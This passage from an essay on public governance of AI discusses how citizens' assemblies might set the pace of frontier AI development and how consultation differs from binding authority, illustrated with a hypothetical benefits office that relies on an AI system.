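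In a later essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that a global assembly could help companies and countries slow down together. They compare companies and countries in the AI race to hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Each hunter will stay if confident that the others will. Independent evaluators could check whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace, and an assembly independent of companies and governments could be a more trustworthy witness for everyone. This might work if the racers mainly fear one another, but it wouldn't restrain a government that wanted to win even if its rivals slowed down.

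DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, prefers local and regional ones. It argues that global consultations tend to produce vague advice that nobody can enforce, whereas a city council can act on a precise recommendation about its own schools or police. But a city can't control the pace of AI development, so local assemblies are better suited to decisions about using AI than about building it.

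### Turning consultation into authority

A public body that consults people remains free to ignore their views, but when people have authority, their decision changes what the body may do. Such authority requires a binding mandate, a power to refuse and a route of appeal. The hypothetical benefits office, where nine officials approve an AI's decisions in batches, shows the difference.

| | Consultation | Authority |
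|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The office asks 40 residents for advice about its AI system | The law makes the office follow their conditions unless elected legislators vote to overrule them |
| Refusal | The office can renew the contract whatever the residents think | The contract ends unless the residents approve it |
| Appeal | A claimant can complain to the office | A tribunal can order a trained official to decide her case again, and residents can sue if the office ignores their conditions |

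The residents could, for instance, refuse to renew the contract until the office had trained enough caseworkers to work without the AI. They would need to decide before the office became so dependent on the AI that refusing would stop everybody's payments.

In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) proposes that before signing an AI contract, a school board or public agency should publish who could suspend the system, let the people affected question the terms, and explain which of their concerns had changed the agreement. This would make it embarrassing to ignore those people, but the board or agency could still sign over their objections.

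Appeals matter because even a system the public has approved will sometimes treat a person unjustly. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warned that gaps between regulators leave some people harmed by AI with no way to get redress. A citizens' assembly can recommend closing those gaps but can't hear thousands of individual cases.

A serious objection to giving an assembly authority is that voters didn't elect its members and can't remove them. Forty people chosen by lot could block an AI system that most of the public wanted. They would have a better claim to that power if an elected legislature had granted it and could take it back, and if legislators or voters could overrule their decisions. Irish voters did this in 2024, when they rejected two constitutional amendments that had grown out of an assembly's work. Companies could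 similarly give an outside assembly a veto over some of their models' rules, but a company that could cancel the veto at will would only be consulting the public.
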